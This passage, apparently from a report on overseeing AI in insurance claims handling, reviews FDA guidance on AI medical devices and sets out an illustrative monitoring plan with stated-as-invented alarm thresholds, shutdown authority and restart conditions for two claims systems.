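The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI products used in diagnosis. Its guidance on managing these products throughout their life, including monitoring after launch, has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a priority for the fiscal year that began in October. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for public comments on how to regulate and monitor devices that use generative AI.

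One part of the FDA's guidance, on predetermined change control plans, is already final, although it is not binding. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the manufacturer must carry them out exactly as planned. Software that only processes insurance claims would not normally count as a medical device, but the insurer can put a similar plan into its contract with the seller.

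### The insurer's monitoring plan

All the figures in this plan are invented. The insurer should replace them with levels based on its own records.

| Measure | Frequency | Alarm level | Who can switch the system off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A: stability index and share of blank fields | Weekly | Higher than in any week of a stable reference year | Duty manager |
| Product A: improper claims among 200 randomly chosen flags | Monthly | 38 or fewer (49 expected) | Duty manager |
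| Product A: improper claims among 500 randomly chosen unflagged claims | Quarterly | 5 or more (2 expected) | Duty manager |
| Product A: wrong flags by language | Quarterly | One group's rate more than 1.25 times the other's | Duty manager |
| Product B: refusals, tool failures and steps per claim | Daily | Twice the usual level | Duty manager or medical director |
| Product B: 300 fixed test claims | Weekly and before any update | Any group of claims scores lower than in all of 20 earlier runs, twice in a row | Duty manager or medical director |
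| Product B: 130 graded live decisions | Monthly | 8 or more wrong | Duty manager or medical director |

The monthly check on flags would very probably have caught the fall in Product A's precision. A sample of 200 flags would contain 38 or fewer improper claims about 95% of the time if precision had fallen to 15%, and about 4% of the time if it had stayed at 25%.

Some alarms will be false. If six independent monthly checks each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm in about a quarter of months. Most alarms should therefore first prompt a closer look by a named person within a few days. If patients may be losing treatment in the meantime, the duty manager should switch the system off without waiting to learn the cause, because a delay could leave hundreds of patients wrongly refused, while a needless stop takes up some of the insurer's staff time.

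Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it. The head of claims should approve a restart only after staff have found the cause of the drift, the system has passed the fixed tests again, and assessors have graded a new sample of the decisions it made on live claims while it had no power to act on them. Staff should also re-examine the refusals made since the last check that found nothing wrong, because the drift may have begun well before the alarm.
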